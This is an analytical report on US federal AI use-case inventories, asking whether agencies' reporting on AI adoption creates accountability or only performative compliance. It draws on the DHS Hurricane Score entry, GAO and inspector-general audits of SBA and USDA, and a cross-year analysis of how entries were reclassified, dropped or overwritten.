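# Whether voluntary reporting on AI adoption creates accountability or performative compliance

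## What is reported about AI use, and what would make the reporting accountable?

Governments and companies report on AI adoption by publishing accounts of the AI systems they use and the rules they apply to them. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened some of the first municipal lists in 2020, and a report for the Global Partnership on AI counted 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide by 2024, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Supporters expect such reports to help citizens, journalists and legislators find systems that harm people, while critics suspect they mostly produce paperwork. Much of the reporting is voluntary, and much of the rest is required but carries no penalty for doing it badly.

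### One entry

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists a tool called the Hurricane Score in its 2025 inventory. DHS's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used it on people who live in the United States under supervision while their immigration cases proceed. Nearly 200,000 people were in that supervision program, according to Fortune (2024).

In the *Hurricane Score* entry, DHS explains that an analyst or officer gives the model information ICE already holds about a participant. The model returns a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated risk that the person will abscond. Officers may weigh the score, along with other factors, when they decide whether to tighten or loosen someone's supervision. ICE built the model in-house, trained it on inactive cases from the same program, and has used it since February 2019. Its variables include age and sex or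 gender. DHS concedes that a wrong score could lead to stricter requirements for someone.

DHS also classed the tool as high-impact, which since 2025 has been the US category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS therefore had to answer nine more questions, all about safeguards, and it answered every one.

The answers are disappointing. DHS answers yes to pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review, with the review done by its own chief AI officer. It marks a fail-safe as "not applicable". It says nobody can appeal because law, operational limitations or governmentwide guidance precludes it, but does not specify which. DHS selected this wording from preset options. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the inventory, set the questions in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency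 Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Seven of the nine safeguard questions are multiple choice, and an eighth is a list of boxes to tick. Agencies can use their own words only in the question on potential impacts. OMB does not ask for an error rate, a test result or a copy of the assessment in any of the nine.

So a reader of the entry cannot learn how often the score is wrong, for whom, or how heavily officers rely on it. The entry describes the inputs only vaguely, as "case management details and participant actions." Fortune had already reported more specific inputs from a letter by a DHS official named Hysen, including a person's number of violations, time in the program and possession of a travel document. Hysen insisted that the score only informs human decisions. *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, written by advocates and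 published in Tech Policy Press, describes a tool with more reach, which ICE used to decide whether to release people from detention and on what terms to monitor them. An outsider cannot resolve this disagreement about the score's influence from the entry. The article also interprets an earlier version of the entry to mean that DHS would not tell the person scored, or that person's attorney, about the result. The 2025 form has no question about notice.

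### Three kinds of report

The Hurricane Score entry is one row in an AI use-case inventory, a published list describing each AI use a government body has or plans. Europeans and Canadians usually call such a list a register and often include simpler algorithms. The consolidated US inventory for 2025 had 3,611 entries. Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, had 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full register.

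Agencies also publish documents that cover the whole agency. A compliance plan sets out how an agency will meet central government rules on AI, and a transparency statement describes its AI use and governance in general terms. US agencies also had to publish an AI strategy by the end of September 2025. These documents describe committees, policies and intentions, without necessarily naming any specific AI system.

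Companies also issue responsible-AI reports, which describe their principles, internal reviews and product tests. Each company largely chooses what to include. Das, Tessono and colleagues cite research finding that voluntary ethics charters, which are similar, create an appearance of accountability without necessarily making anything enforceable.

Reports differ in how much pressure organizations face to publish them, as well as in what they contain. Reporting can be voluntary, as most corporate reports are. It can carry a penalty, as in financial accounting, where a listed company that misstates its earnings risks fines and lawsuits. Or a law or policy can require a report, but with no sanction if it is missing or wrong.

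The US federal inventory belongs in this middle group, although both an executive order and a statute require it. President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. According to *Federal AI Use Case Repository*, a page on the resulting central website, the order required agencies to list their current and planned AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones, and to share the lists with the public "to the extent practicable". Congress put the duty into statute in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. OMB writes the detailed instructions. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required extra safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. A new administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which merged the two labels into "high-impact".

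Despite an executive order, a statute and two memoranda, very little happens to an agency that reports badly. OMB's 2025 guidance sets deadlines and required fields but names no sanction for omitting a system or describing it wrongly. OMB reviews submissions "in line with" those fields, which checks their form more than their accuracy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, can recommend changes but cannot compel them. In December 2023 it found incomplete and inaccurate inventories and made 35 recommendations on federal AI requirements to 19 agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, by July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of the recommendations and the other 16 had not implemented theirs.

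The closest thing to a penalty is OMB's order that agencies "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacked the minimum safeguards by April 3, 2026, but the order doesn't cover bad reporting. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard with a written finding, provided the agency publishes a summary. FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) that DHS posted its updated safeguard answers in July, months after the deadline.

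### Accountable to whom?

People call almost anything good in government "accountable". Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These might be a fine or only bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum can impose them. For example, an auditor might expose waste, and parliament might then put pressure on the minister.

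Voluntary reporting by a company could meet this definition, because Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. But he requires that sanctions be possible, even if they are never imposed, because that possibility is the difference between "non-committal provision of information and being held to account".

The published Hurricane Score entry provided information and some explanation but little justification, since a "yes" on testing gives no reason to think the tests were good. DHS also did not address the account to anyone in particular, whereas Bovens requires a specific forum and excludes general information for the public.

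Questioning has to come from elsewhere. OMB lets agencies print an email address for public inquiries, but its guidance doesn't require them to reply. When FedScoop asked DHS about its revised inventory, the department did not respond before publication. Any reader of the entry can pass judgment, but only someone with power over ICE, such as Congress, a court or OMB, can enforce it. The person with the bad score has no way to appeal.

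Publication makes the later steps easier, because a congressional committee cannot ask about a tool it does not know exists. For this reason, Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability, but he says it is not enough.

### Reports that satisfy the form

The suspicion that reporting is a performance has a basis in organizational theory. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organizations survive less by working efficiently than by having structures that outsiders consider proper. These structures often don't suit the daily work, so organizations keep them for show, get the work done informally, and avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

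They expected it where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, for example, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. The Hurricane Score is also hard to judge, because nobody outside DHS can examine the "sufficient monitoring protocols" and see whether they work.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith that holds such organizations together was in no way fraudulent and often led people to make a real effort. An official who ticks "yes" for an assessment that took place is telling the truth, even if the assessment changed nothing. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think the more important question is whether it changed anything. Older research looked for a gap between policy and practice, where an organization announces a rule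 and ignores it. Bromley and Powell argue that a gap between means and ends, where staff carry out the policy faithfully but its connection to the goal is unclear, has become more common and does more damage. They expect organizations in this position to become more complex internally, to reform themselves constantly and to divert resources from their core work. An agency could hire people to assess every high-impact tool on its list, keep producing wrong scores at the same rate, and still pass an audit that checked only whether the assessments existed.

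Performative compliance is reporting that formally meets a requirement but leaves practice unchanged, without outsiders being able to tell. Practice means what the organization does with its AI and to the people affected, so new paperwork alone does not count as a change.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that better disclosure would fix this. They dispute the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. Two of the ten limitations of transparency they list apply directly to inventories. First, exposure achieves little when an institution has no reason to fear it, and may make the public more cynical. Second, transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information, though they seldom have the time or the standing to do so. A person under ICE supervision who found the Hurricane Score entry would know that a score probably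 existed and that there was no way to contest it.

A good reply to this is that having to publish a report may change how an agency behaves before anyone reads it. To fill in the form, somebody at the agency has to find the system, work out who owns it and ask whether anyone ever tested it. If the answers are awkward, the agency may make repairs. This fits Bovens's view of accountability, which includes prevention and anticipation as well as scrutiny after the fact.

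The argument that reporting disciplines agencies internally is plausible, and probably true of some agencies some of the time. But an official who expects no reader and no consequence has little reason to do more than complete the form. Outsiders also cannot see internal discipline, so an agency's assurance that the exercise was useful to its staff deserves no more trust than any other unchecked answer. Reporting can also be useful without making anyone accountable. Canada's government, for example, expected its register to reduce duplication between departments, which is a sensible aim but does not hold anyone to account.

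### Three tests

The completeness of an inventory depends on coverage and field completion. Coverage is the share of AI systems in use that appear in the list, and field completion is the share of required questions that an entry answers. DHS scores well on field completion for the Hurricane Score, but that does not measure coverage. Measuring coverage takes evidence from outside the list, such as contracts, court filings or a leak. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are lawfully exempt from filing inventories, so the lists can omit much of the AI the government runs even when agencies comply fully. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry merely to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders cannot object to the absence of a system they have never heard of. Few omissions, scattered at random, would count in favor of accountability. Even a long list would count as performance if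 omissions clustered among the most sensitive systems or blanks clustered in the safeguard fields.

A statement is verifiable if someone outside the reporting body can test it against other evidence. The Hurricane Score's reported start date is verifiable, at least in principle, because an old contract or case file could contradict it. Outsiders can't test a claim that training is "sufficient", because DHS decides what counts as sufficient. Reports support accountability when they contain claims that could turn out false and identify the documents that would show it. A report of unsupported "yes" answers is performative even if every answer is true, because an honest agency and a careless one would file the same answers.

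The effect of reporting on behavior matters most and is the hardest to establish. Good evidence would be an organization fixing, restricting or dropping a system, or giving people a way to contest it, because it had to report. A change that merely coincides with reporting is weak evidence. ICE retired the Hurricane Score in the July 2026 update, but disclosure may not be why. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, could only guess to FedScoop that the tool had not helped ICE in the way it intended. Reporting can also change behavior for the worse, if an agency moves a system into a lower risk category and so avoids the questions about safeguards. That is performative compliance, as is a steady flow of new assessments and committees that leaves the systems and their errors unchanged.

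## How much federal AI use do the US inventories capture?

Das and colleagues compared three releases of the consolidated US inventory and found that it grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Agencies compile the lists themselves, and auditors have found them both listing ordinary software as AI and leaving out AI that they were using, so the totals are an unreliable measure of how much AI the government runs.

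### What the totals count

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* says reported use cases rose 105% from 2024 to 2025, while FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* puts the increase at 70%. The articles agree on the 2025 count, but Government Executive used an earlier count for 2024 of 1,757, while FedScoop's percentage is consistent with the later count of 2,133. The lower rate is fairer because the higher one counts 376 entries from 2024 as new in 2025.

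Even the 70% does not measure adoption alone, because the total also depends on what agencies are told to count. In GAO's review of the 2022 inventories, NASA was one of the two agencies with the most uses. Its total then fell between 2023 and 2024, as did the Energy Department's. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that officials at both agencies attributed the declines to the 2024 instructions, which had clarified the definition of research and development. In 2025 NASA listed 425 uses, more than any agency except the Department of Health and Human Services. NASA's actual use of AI is unlikely to have fallen and then risen this sharply.

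The government-wide figures are similarly odd. GAO counted about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies for 2022, yet the consolidated file for 2023 had only 710 entries. Agencies presumably did not stop two-fifths of their AI uses in the year after chatbots became popular, so the two counts may cover different things. The 2022 form asked whether each use could be made public, so GAO may have counted some that the public never saw.

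The totals also include AI that is not yet in use or no longer in use, because agencies must list planned uses, pilots and uses they retired within the past year, along with those in operation. Agencies reported that only about 200 of the roughly 1,200 uses for 2022 were current. More recently, GAO looked at generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. Eleven agencies reported 282 generative uses for 2024, and 159 of those had not gone beyond a stated need, a purchase or development.

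The same AI system can also appear in more than one entry. Two Justice Department bureaus each have an entry titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", after the same commercial product. That is reasonable in a list of uses, since two offices can use one product for different purposes, but it means that 3,611 is not a count of distinct AI systems.

Some of the growth is certainly real. At the same 11 agencies, generative uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, a jump that a change in the definition of research can't plausibly explain. According to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 40 uses of all kinds in 2023 and 229 in 2024. By 2025 VA had 367. But the totals alone don't show how much of an increase is new AI rather than old AI that an agency has only now reported.

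### What agencies may leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out their national security uses, as Government Executive reported. Outsiders can't say how much AI these exemptions remove from the count, but it is probably a lot. GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, including the Defense Department, but left that department out when it counted uses because the department is exempt from some of the inventory requirements.

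Agencies still report common commercial AI tools, but in much less detail than before. In 2024 they described commercial AI in individual entries and indicated whether each use was one of 19 common tasks, such as summarizing a long report. In 2025 OMB moved these tools to a separate file. Each agency now answers yes or no for each of 20 tasks and names the products it uses, without describing any individual use.

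For some agencies, this table is the entire inventory. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) found no uses it had to report beyond commercial products. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists AI uses such as prioritizing incoming emails and writing first drafts of documents. It names Microsoft's M365 Copilot as the product for both and estimates the number of licenses or users as "1-100", but does not identify which documents are drafted with AI.

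OMB defends the change by arguing that AI is now so common in office software that reporting every instance individually is "impracticable", though it accepts that the law does not let agencies omit these uses entirely. The argument is sensible, because readers would struggle to find the Hurricane Score in the inventories if every office that summarizes its meetings with Copilot had to file an entry.

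As a result, the public now knows least about the AI that officials probably use most. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the commercial-tools file named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about the data involved or human oversight. Those questions matter more for a general-purpose assistant than for most software, because the risk depends so heavily on how people use it. An official could use the same product to tidy up a meeting invitation or to summarize the medical evidence in a benefits claim, and a "yes" beside "summarizing" would cover both.

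The separate file also makes growth harder to interpret. The share of agencies reporting that they summarize long reports with commercial AI rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Das and colleagues think some of the increase reflects real adoption, but some probably comes from the new format, since ticking one box for a whole agency is easier than writing an entry for each use. Moving commercial tools out of the main list probably also lowered the 2025 total, so the 70% figure probably understates the growth in reported AI.

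### Missing lists, blank fields and software that isn't AI

A missing inventory is the easiest failure to detect, because anyone can check an agency's website. *The bureaucratic challenge to AI governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a study of how agencies were carrying out their AI duties, counted the agencies that had published no inventory. According to Das and colleagues' summary, roughly half or more of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory. Executive Order 13960 had been in force since December 2020, so many agencies were failing at a basic task. But a count of missing inventories doesn't show how much AI was missing, because an agency with no inventory might have dozens of systems or none.

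For its December 2023 report, GAO collected the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and compared them with the official instructions. Three agencies reported having no uses of AI. Of the 20 that reported some, only five gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 gave incomplete or inaccurate data, and some left out basic facts such as whether a use was planned or already running. Two agencies listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

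"Comprehensive" overstates what those five agencies achieved. GAO meant only that they had supplied the required information about each use they reported. An agency could have met that standard by filling in every field for ten systems while leaving out another ten that it was using.

GAO recommended that the 15 agencies fix their inventories, but by July 2025 none had carried out that recommendation. Agencies had carried out four other GAO recommendations: two on programs that rotate staff between agencies, one on a roadmap for OMB's policy guidance, and one on the Transportation Department's authority to regulate AI. Some agencies tried to satisfy GAO on inventories. DHS submitted its 2023 inventory, but GAO found remaining gaps in it. Transportation sent one that followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not give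 GAO a copy.

An inventory may have improved since 2022 even if GAO's recommendation is still open. Most of GAO's notes on these 15 recommendations date from 2024, and agencies have published two more rounds of inventories since then. But outdated notes do not explain every open recommendation, because Harris told Congress in September 2025 that VA had still not carried out the one GAO made to it.

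GAO also tested, on a very small scale, whether listed AI was really AI. For a February 2024 report on cybersecurity at DHS, it examined the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory, and officials conceded that one was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them, but it acknowledged that this review did not include checking whether a use was AI.

Two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate for DHS, let alone for the whole government. GAO's finding about the process is more informative, because a department that never checks whether its entries are AI can't know how many are mistaken. These mistakes inflate the total, but they are less harmful than omissions because readers can see an entry and question it.

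In response, DHS wrote new guidance in October 2024 that makes an inventory manager in each part of the department responsible for accuracy. The managers must consult people with technical knowledge of each use before deciding whether it belongs on the list, and a department-wide official then reviews the submissions. This improves the procedure, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented because DHS had written the guidance. However, GAO did not report a new sample of entries to see whether DHS now labels them correctly.

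The inventories have improved in other ways too. According to Das and colleagues, among entries that had to state whether staff or contractors had developed the AI, the share with no answer fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025. Blank answers about demographic variables, such as age and sex, fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. OMB now publishes the agencies' lists together on GitHub, a code-sharing website, which makes them much easier to compare, as FedScoop (2026) noted. Before the 2024 release, readers had to collect them from each agency, often in incompatible formats.

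Progress has been slower on some of the most important questions. In both 2024 and 2025, fewer than half of the entries required to state whether a use had security authorization did so. As of April 2026, the 2025 file had no answer about potential impacts for 102 deployed high-impact uses, 44.9% of the total. VA, the department with the most high-impact uses, accounted for 94 of those blanks.

### Systems missing from the lists

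Auditors can spot blank fields by reading an inventory, but they need outside evidence to find systems that are missing from it, and few have looked for that evidence. Das and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of agencies did not explain in their compliance plans under the 2024 memorandum how they would make their inventories comprehensive.

Auditors have examined the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and advises small companies, more closely than any other agency. For GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, they interviewed SBA officials and obtained an internal list of the agency's AI. They found that SBA published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, more than five years after the executive order. That inventory, for 2025, was due on January 28, so it was about six weeks late, rather than the two months reported in the FedScoop article.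 The lack of inventories for earlier years matters more than this delay.

SBA officials told GAO that from 2021 through 2023 they believed the agency had no AI that it needed to report publicly. They were wrong, because in 2021 SBA had adopted a machine learning tool to prevent fraud in its COVID-19 loan programs. The officials explained that nobody had asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer, who runs the agency's technology.

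This explanation is believable, and in one respect more worrying than a cover-up, because any agency could make the same mistake without noticing. It also shows a weakness in GAO's 2023 audit, which presumably counted SBA among the three agencies that reported no uses of AI. The audit compared inventories with instructions, which could not reveal that an agency with an empty inventory was running a fraud model.

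In 2024 SBA introduced a central form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and compiled an internal inventory of 21 AI uses. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024 but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether SBA had sent the list to OMB as required. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions.

According to SBA officials, all 21 uses had been retired, paused or never deployed as of March 2025, when the agency suspended its AI for a review. The SBA still should have produced a 2024 inventory, because agencies must report pilots, unfinished projects and recently retired uses as well as those in full operation. The statuses also rely on officials' accounts, and the agency has few records from the period.

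The inventory that SBA finally published listed seven AI uses, all with operational dates in 2025. But officials told GAO that these uses were in early development, had no end users and were not close to full implementation, and that the pause on AI therefore remained in effect. A reader who relied on the dates would have believed that SBA was already operating seven AI systems.

In September 2026 another watchdog, SBA's inspector general (an independent auditor inside the agency), found that the new inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that SBA signed in January with Palantir, a data analysis company. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

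SBA may not have broken a reporting rule by leaving the pilot out, because it signed the Palantir contract in 2026 and the March inventory covered 2025. OMB requires agencies to update their inventories once a year and only encourages them to do so more often. An agency can therefore start using a tool in January and leave it off the public list for about a year without breaking the rules, even if the tool is flagging people's loans during that time.

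Public federal records listed the contract as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", and in July SBA (2026) announced in a news release that it was expanding its work with Palantir. The public could have learned more about the program from SBA's press office than from its AI inventory. But SBA had an obvious reason to advertise a crackdown on fraud, and would have less reason to publicize a tool that might embarrass it. Contracts and press releases can reveal some omissions from the inventories, but they will tend to miss systems that agencies bought quietly or built themselves.

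The inspector general made six recommendations, including that SBA create a process for collecting AI uses from across the agency and update the list at least annually. SBA agreed to all six, according to Bracken. SBA officials had told GAO that they had introduced an agency-wide collection form in 2024, so either the form was no longer in use or it was not enough.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the inspector general of the much larger Department of Agriculture (USDA), covers the 82 operational uses in the department's 2024 inventory. The inspectors concluded that they could not verify the inventory as complete and accurate, because USDA compiled it once a year by asking the owners of AI uses to report them. They did not report finding a specific missing system, but they warned that relying on self-reporting can create "a false sense of security",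 since the department may not know about tools that employees use without approval.

In the same report, the inspectors marked USDA as compliant with the requirement to publish an inventory every year. Both findings were correct. USDA met the requirement by publishing a list, whether or not the list contained the department's AI.

Comparing the inventory with USDA's security records was unlikely to help much in finding missing AI. USDA requires every system to have a formal security authorization before it operates, and staff must keep the paperwork in a central database. USDA OIG found that 73 of the 82 uses already in the inventory had no such authorization before they began operating and did not appear in the database.

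The inspectors also chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for the documents behind their classification. The department's technology office had not performed or documented the classification reviews as required. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgment, the result can't be generalized to all 82, but it does mean that the lack of high-impact labels at USDA was weak evidence that the department had no high-impact AI.

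None of these audits estimates coverage for the whole government, which would require an independent count of the AI in use. The closest count is a 2020 census that found 157 uses at 64 of 142 federal agencies, but it predates the inventories and is far too old to serve as a denominator now. The known omissions at SBA don't support a government-wide estimate either, because one small agency with unusually poor records may not resemble the rest. Still, auditors who looked beyond SBA's published list found an unlisted system on two occasions, which is a bad sign. Both were fraud-detection tools, which can affect people much more than an email assistant does.

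USDA has accepted that an annual request for information is not enough. It promised to add an AI checklist to all its technology purchases by the end of June 2026. The process will include confirmation that each AI use is in the inventory and has an impact determination, and the chief AI officer or a delegate will approve or reject each submission. A purchase leaves a record whether or not the system's owner reports it, so the checklist should catch AI that the annual request missed. It would not catch a free chatbot an employee opens in a web browser.

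## Can a reader follow one AI system from one year's inventory to the next?

An inventory entry describes an AI use at a single point in time, so a reader has to compare this year's entry with last year's to find out whether an agency repaired a faulty tool, dropped a safeguard or merely reworded its answers. OMB requires agencies to report an ID for every use, which could have made this comparison easy. But OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) let agencies delete the ID column from their public files, and the 2025 guidance kept that option. The consolidated file for 2024 has no ID column. The files for 2023 and 2025 have one, but their IDs are in different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no ID.

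Officials may be able to follow systems that the public cannot. OMB tells agencies not to reuse the ID of a retired use, which would make little sense unless IDs were meant to carry over from year to year. VA's entries in the 2025 file have IDs such as VA-24-5501, and the "24" suggests that VA assigned them in 2024.

### Linking the entries

Without usable IDs, Das and colleagues had to work out which entries described the same AI use. They compared entries only within the same agency, and ignored capital letters, punctuation and the word "AI" in titles. They first matched identical titles, which produced 1,126 links between 2024 and 2025. When an agency had several entries with the same title, they used bureau names to tell them apart, which added 18 links. They found another 18 where one long title began with the full text of the other, as with a National Archives search tool whose 2025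 title added a nickname.

They then scored the remaining entries for similarity, from 0 to 1. The title contributed 72% of the score, the description 20% and the bureau 8%. An algorithm chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score within each agency, and the first author, Dipto Das, reviewed the pairs that passed a minimum score. Das accepted 170 of the 186 candidates for 2024 to 2025, which brought the total to 1,332 linked pairs.

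Das could not decide these cases by score alone. Das accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, though they scored only 0.51 because their descriptions added nothing to the score, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored almost as high at 0.48. Someone else might have decided some pairs differently, and there is no benchmark to check the decisions against. Still, exact rules produced 87% of the links, so a few bad judgments would not change the main findings.

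The links cover 62% of the 2024 entries, and the other 801 have no known successor. Agencies may have dropped those uses, renamed them, or merged or split their entries. HHS, the health department, warned that use cases in its 2024 inventory "come in various sizes", so one entry might cover a whole platform and another a single feature of it. Another 137 of the 2024 entries came from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. If the State Department took over any of that agency's AI, a method that compares entries only within an agency would miss it.

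The linked entries show how uses changed between 2024 and 2025, which no single release can. Agencies were still planning, buying or developing 543 of the linked uses in 2024. By 2025 they had retired more of them (128) than they had fully deployed (75). Future readers may find it harder to track retired uses. In 2024 OMB told agencies to keep these uses in the inventory and mark them as no longer in use, but under the 2025 guidance agencies can drop a retired use after listing it in one more inventory.

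OMB does not ask every question about every use, so an agency may correctly leave a question blank once it no longer applies. To avoid counting these blanks as lost answers, Das and colleagues compared answers only when the question was required for the same use in both years. They could not do this for 2023, because that year's release did not document which questions were required.

New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) shows why this precaution matters. New America criticizes DHS for leaving questions about adverse impacts, demographic disparities and appeals unanswered in 90% of cases, and says the reasons are unclear. OMB's 2024 guidance explains most of these gaps, because it required answers only for rights- or safety-impacting uses. By New America's count, DHS put only 20% of its uses in that group.

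The precaution leaves very little to compare on safeguards. For 548 of the 1,332 linked uses, agencies had to report in both years how they had obtained the system, but they had to report on an impact assessment in both years for only 26.

### New questions, old systems

Das and colleagues describe three ways the public record changed between releases. In the first, which they call "redrawing", OMB changed the questions. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

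The drop from 62 fields to 36 is a smaller loss than it appears, because 11 of the 62 were only boxes for explaining an answer of "other" or "no". In 2025, OMB also added useful questions about operator training and fail-safes. Instead of asking whether a privacy official had assessed the use, it asked for a link to the published privacy assessment, if one exists, which is an improvement because a reader can open the link and check.

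OMB removed some important questions about how agencies control their AI. In 2024, agencies had to say whether documentation such as performance metrics was available for internal review. They reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries and none for 16.3%. OMB dropped the question in 2025, so readers can't tell from the 2025 file whether documentation has improved.

OMB also stopped asking whether an AI system could take a significant action without direct human involvement. In 2024, more than 60% of the answers were "no". Those answers were not necessarily reliable, since New America found that DHS listed only one project as having significant effects without human intervention, although at least 58 project descriptions mentioned automation. New America could find this discrepancy only because DHS had to answer the question.

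Smaller changes also made entries harder to check or compare. In 2024 agencies had to give the contract number for any system a vendor built, which a reader could look up in procurement records. In 2025 they only had to name the vendor. Among 425 linked uses for which agencies said in both years who built the system, the reported share built at least partly in-house rose from 60.0% to 77.4%. OMB had also reworded the options, and the file doesn't show how much of the increase came from the rewording rather than from a shift toward government-built AI.

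### Leaving the top category

Das and colleagues call the second mechanism "gating", because the category an agency chooses for a use determines which questions it must answer, including those about safeguards.

Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had rated rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 228 stayed in the top category, called "high-impact" in 2025. Agencies moved 16 of the other 44 to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", a label that requires a written justification, and 28 to "not high-impact", a label without that requirement. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28, including all of VA's.

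This rule is badly designed. An agency has to explain why a use isn't high-impact only if it acknowledges that the use looks high-impact. An agency that wanted to avoid questions would answer "no," which requires no explanation.

The figures do not show that agencies reclassified uses for that purpose. Agencies also moved 13 linked uses in the other direction, from neither rights- nor safety-impacting to high-impact, which created more work for them. Some of the downgrades may have been correct, since OMB had merged two categories into one and agencies had another year to think about each system. But if an agency gives no reason for a downgrade, a reader cannot tell whether it was correcting the classification or evading the requirements.

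Similar systems sometimes ended up in different categories. The Justice Department had two 2025 entries for PATTERN, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The Bureau of Prisons did not class it as high-impact, but another bureau did. VA had rated two lines of Vivid ultrasound machines as both rights- and safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it described their outputs identically but classed only one as high-impact, and it explained neither decision.

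DHS had revised its categories before the 2024 list came out. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* says that DHS initially presumed that all its immigration AI affected rights, then withdrew many of those ratings by interpreting "principal basis" strictly. According to New America, the share of DHS uses rated rights- or safety-impacting fell from 33% before the revision to 20% after it. Just Security thinks DHS too quickly exempted tools whose output a human reviews. For example, DHS did not rate a system that detects people near the border as rights-impacting because an agent looks at the output before acting, even though the alert is meant to start a process that may end in someone's detention.

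### One sentence for 32 systems

The written justifications are often too generic to help. The Justice Department gives the same one for all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category, a sentence that begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" and then repeats the legal definition. One of these uses is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product. The department described its outputs in identical words in 2024 and 2025, but used the standard sentence to justify moving it out of the rights-impacting category. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and after the move it no longer had to answer it.

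Across the government, the 109 justifications contain only 69 distinct texts. Most of the repetition is in the Justice Department's 32 justifications, since the other 77 must contain at least 68 different texts. A unique text can still be uninformative. In several entries, the Energy Department states only that the use is in development and that its impact "has not been determined", which might justify postponing the classification but doesn't support the one it chose.

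Readers can't tell from boilerplate whether an official considered each system carefully, because it leaves out details such as what else an investigator looks at before acting on an Accurint result. The best defense of boilerplate is that a standard sentence can be true of 32 systems, and even a careful official might paste it in because government lawyers like approved wording.

The problem is older than the 2025 form. In the 2024 inventory, US Customs and Border Protection used the same paragraph about risks for every rights- or safety-impacting use that had not received an extension of the safeguards deadline. According to Just Security, these made up a third of all such uses that DHS had deployed. In the paragraph, the agency says that it has identified and mitigated risks, but that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". One of these uses was CBP One, a phone app for asylum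 seekers. Critics had reported that the app glitched often and failed to recognize darker-skinned migrants. DHS had published extensive details of the app's AI in a privacy assessment months earlier, so it is hard to believe that every fact about the app's risks was too sensitive to print.

### Answers that came and went

The third mechanism is "overwriting", where an agency's new answer to an old question replaces the previous answer in the current file. Das and colleagues counted how often answers appeared or vanished among linked uses for which agencies had to respond in both years. OMB had changed the wording or options of some questions, including those on data and safeguards, so the comparisons are imperfect.

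| Question | Uses required to answer in both years | Blank in 2024, answered in 2025 | Answered in 2024, blank in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description of the data | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Security authorization | 548 | 110 | 89 |
| Personally identifiable information | 485 | 102 | 90 |
| Impact assessment | 26 | 0 | 9 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 26 | 1 | 9 |
| Appeals | 26 | 1 | 9 |

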